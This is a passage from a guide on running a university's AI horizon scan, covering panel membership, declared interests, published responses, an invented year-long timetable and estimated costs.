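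Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, propose an international body to watch how the nuclear industry uses AI. They warn about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, usually because the two are not separate enough in their organisation, finances or legal status. For the same reason, a university's scan coordinator should report to the registrar or university secretary, not to the director of an AI institute or the manager who buys AI products.

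### Practical safeguards

A scan panel should include several students and junior staff, because one student among a dozen professors is easy to ignore. The university should pay the students, or only those who can afford to work for nothing will take part. The panel also needs more than one kind of sceptic, because someone who thinks AI is overrated will challenge different claims from someone who thinks the university underestimates its dangers.

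Each member should declare research funding, shareholdings and anything their department stands to gain. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove most of the experts, so the coordinator could instead calculate the ranking with and without their scores. Suppose five of 15 members work in computing and give "shortage of computing power for research" 900 points out of 1,000, while the other ten give it 500. The average is 633 with the computing staff and 500 without them. The computing staff may know more about the problem, so the panel should ask for their evidence before discounting their scores.

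The university should publish the list, the panel members' interests and the issues the panel rejected. It can withhold details that would help an attacker or weaken its negotiating position, but it should keep a dated copy of them for later reviewers.

Leadership should then respond to every issue in writing within two months, saying whether it will act, watch the issue or do neither. Each response needs to give a reason and name a responsible person. Doing neither is acceptable, because a university can't act on everything, and a recorded reason lets a later reviewer see whether it was sound.

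A university should set dates for reviewing a scan before the scan begins. A quick check after a year can add issues that have appeared since, as Estlund and Hudson Vitale's check did. After three years, someone from outside the panel should list what turned out to matter to the university before reading the old scan.

### An illustrative year at a medium-sized university

The plan below is invented. It assumes a university with 15,000 students and 2,500 staff that subscribes to a shared scan. The registrar is responsible for the work, and a coordinator spends one day a week on it. The panel has 12 members:

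- four academics from different faculties, two of them early in their careers
- one person each from finance, estates and IT
- three students, including a doctoral student
- a local employer and an academic from another university

| When | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| September | The registrar lists the large commitments the university expects to sign within two years | List of decisions |
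| October | Each member submits two issues, and only then sees the 15 issues from the shared scan | Up to 39 issues |
| November | Members declare their interests and score the issues privately | Shortlist of 12 |
| December–January | Each member investigates two issues that someone else submitted | Evidence for and against each issue |
| February | The panel holds a one-day workshop and scores the issues again | Six issues, plus any from a separate severity list |
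| March | The heads of finance, estates, IT and teaching estimate what each response would cost and how long it would take | Issues matched to decisions |
| April–May | The vice-chancellor's team responds to each issue | Published list and responses |
| June | The governing body discusses the responses alongside the budget | Decisions, and triggers with named owners |
| July | An outsider reviews an earlier scan | Published look back |

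Members submit their own issues before they see the shared list so that it doesn't influence what they think of. Suppose the shared list includes AI tutors as a way to save money, and the doctoral student has separately submitted the loss of paid teaching. The coordinator keeps both issues. At the March meeting, the head of IT mentions that the university plans to sign a five-year contract for tutoring software in the autumn. The vice-chancellor's team decides to sign the contract but to set aside part of the savings to pay doctoral students for other teaching, and makes the head of the graduate school responsible.

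Each member would spend about three days on the scan over the year. At £300 a day for staff, £120 for students and £400 for the two outsiders, their time would cost £9,780. The coordinator's day a week would cost about £12,000, so the local work would cost roughly £22,000 in total. The university would also pay £2,143 as its share of the £300,000 scan. If an existing member of staff acted as coordinator, only about £5,600 of all this would be new spending.

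A small college could skip the panel and go straight from the shared list in February to the March meeting. This would save most of the money, but nobody would have raised the doctoral student's issue before the college signed the contract.
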